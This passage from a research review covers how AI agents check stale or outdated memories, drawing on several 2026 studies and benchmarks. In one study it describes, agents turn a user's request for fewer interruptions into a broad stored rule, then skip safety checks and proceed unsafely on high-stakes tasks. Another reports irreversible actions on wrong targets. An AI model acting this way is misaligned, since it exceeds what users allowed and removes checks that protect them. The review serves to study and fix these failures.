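They seem to have treated the ban as a low priority for checking, not as beyond question. With only six memories, four checks are enough to reach it, but an agent with hundreds of memories might never check it. The agent also wouldn't discover the mistake by acting, because an agent that obeys an outdated ban never tries the discount.

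### Directing the checks

To help expose outdated memories, Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory. Three of the six memories had a newer record, including the one about the discount. Agents opened the discount's record 4 points less often than before, with a margin of error from an 11-point fall to a 3-point rise. The result is inconclusive, but it gives no sign that the dates helped. A date can show that a record has changed, but not whether the change affects the decision.

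A one-sentence rule to first check memories that state a limit on one of the options under consideration worked much better. Nakayashiki tested it with three bans in the memory store, one of them out of date. With a single check, agents opened the outdated ban's record 43.7% of the time with the rule and 0.3% without it. Choosing among the three bans at random would give 33%, and individual models ranged from 12% to 96%.

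With two checks, agents opened it 99.7% of the time, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A rule of similar form, telling agents to prefer their oldest memories, had no effect.

The rule selects memories by whether they matter to the decision, not by whether they are out of date. In this scenario, the outdated ban was also the one that blocked the tempting option, so following the rule meant checking it. In other scenarios, an agent following the rule could use both checks on bans that are still valid and miss an outdated fact about something else. Systems that look things up only when the model is unsure have a different weakness, because an outdated ban worded as settled may not trigger a search.

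Models also differ in how they respond to the way a developer identifies the record to check. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave agents one check and added a line to the memory store saying what to verify first. One version of the line contained only the record's number, while the other gave a reason, asking for a record that could undermine an option the agent wasn't planning to take. Both versions pointed to the same record, and each model had 40 attempts.

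| Model | Followed the record number | Followed the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 40 |

A developer who tested the instruction "check record 73" on a GPT-5.6 model would find that it worked perfectly, but could then switch to Opus 5 and find that the model never checked that record.

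### Whether a memory's wording changes checking

Neither Kwon nor Nakayashiki shows whether an agent that reads "the discount probably drove customers away" would open the record more often than one that reads the same claim without "probably". Kwon varied how sure a memory sounded but mostly measured decisions, while Nakayashiki measured checks without varying stated confidence. A direct test would give Nakayashiki's agents memories with Kwon's hedges.

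*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) comes closer to testing which memories agents re-check, because it includes verification as an explicit choice. Its test is called the Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark, though Nakayashiki calls it the Memory Commitment Benchmark. A model sees a piece of information from an earlier conversation and a later situation where it might be useful. The model then chooses whether to save the information permanently, use it only once, verify it against an outside source, or ask the user. For example, if someone said that a restaurant was open tonight and the model is going to rely on this next month, it should verify the information.

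Verification was the right choice in 18 of the 70 main test cases. The researchers asked models to name their choice in one condition and to call a matching tool in another.

| Model | Chose to verify when naming an action (of 18) | Chose to verify when calling a tool (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13 | 1 |

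All four models chose verification less often when they had to call a tool instead of naming an action. The two small models almost stopped choosing it, so a model that names the right action may not take it. But the instructions also differed between the conditions, and Li and colleagues caution that the tools themselves may not explain the drop. Haiku made 17 correct choices, but verification was needed in fewer than half of the cases in which it named verification.

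The benchmark records only the choice and never runs the check. It also doesn't vary stated confidence while keeping the claim the same, so it can't show whether a hedge would have prompted more verification.

Other evidence shows that a memory's content can change whether an agent checks, though the memories studied were about permission, not confidence. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent saved a note about this. In a new session, the agent faced a simulated high-stakes task with an optional check that would have revealed a problem.

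The user had asked only for fewer interruptions, but agents often wrote the request down as a general rule. A model judged 93% of the notes to be broader than what the user had said. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in less than 1% of episodes without a note, but skipped the check and went ahead in 66% of the coding tasks when it had one. It also stopped making checks that wouldn't have interrupted anyone. Giving the agent a transcript of the original conversation instead of its own note usually did less harm.

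Liang and colleagues describe a rewrite that drops the limit "for this clean-up" from a memory, and Kwon describes one that drops the qualifier "I think". Only Liang and colleagues measured the effect on checking, so the effect of dropping "I think" remains a guess.

### Keeping the result of a check

An agent that checks a memory could save the result for later. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for lessons an agent draws from its own tasks, such as how to filter a table on a website. After each task, a language model acting as a verifier reviews the agent's actions and any error messages and test results the agent could see. It scores the work from 1 to 5 on whether the task was complete, the evidence consistent, the actions valid and the lesson likely to apply elsewhere.

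The verifier's probabilities for the five scores count, not just its top choice. For each criterion, the system calculates

score = Σ P(v) × (v − 1)/4,

where P(v) is the probability of giving the score v. If the verifier puts 20% on a 3, 50% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, the result is 0.775. With 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on the other criteria, the average is about 0.74. A lesson becomes active only if this average is at least 0.70 and a separate measure of confidence is at least 0.60. When the average falls in a doubtful middle range or the criteria disagree, the verifier can read the record again, looking specifically at the evidence and the risks.

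MemGuard stores each lesson with the average, the confidence, a verdict (success, failure or uncertain) and the time of the check. It later uses these to decide which lessons to retrieve, which of two conflicting lessons to keep and which to archive. Failed attempts can become warnings.

The researchers tested MemGuard with four models on four sets of terminal, programming and web tasks. It had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations, beating the best earlier memory system by up to 7.9 percentage points. A version that used the verifier only to decide what to save, and then discarded its scores, did worse than MemGuard every time. Keeping the scores therefore helped beyond filtering out bad lessons at the start.

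The verifier judges only the agent's record of a task, so it can approve an unsound lesson that the record makes look sound. Users' remarks pose a different problem, because they can go out of date. A verifier could confirm that a patient said "500 mg" in March, but the memory would still be wrong once the doctor changed the dose. Storing the time of the check would at least show how old the confirmation was, although Nakayashiki's agents made little use of dates.

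*EA-Graph* (2026) links each record of a check to the thing the agent checked, so a coding agent can see when that thing has changed. In seven test projects, agents running on a Haiku model did better with linked records than with ordinary written notes or no notes. Agents running on a Sonnet model often got everything right without linked records, which left little room for improvement.

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) proposes storing a small runnable check with each memory so the agent can test whether the memory still holds. In simulated applications that changed without notice, agents relying on unchecked notes lost 65 points of accuracy. They also took 143 times as many irreversible actions on the wrong target as agents with no memory. The checks brought reliability to within about a point of a system with perfect information about which memories were out of date, and cost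 less than solving each task afresh.

An agent can re-check a stored memory on its own only if it can query a current source, such as a file or an application's settings. For example, it can't check "User takes 500 mg" without access to the current prescription. If it lacks that access, it has to ask the patient, and it will do so only if something in the memory or its instructions prompts it to.
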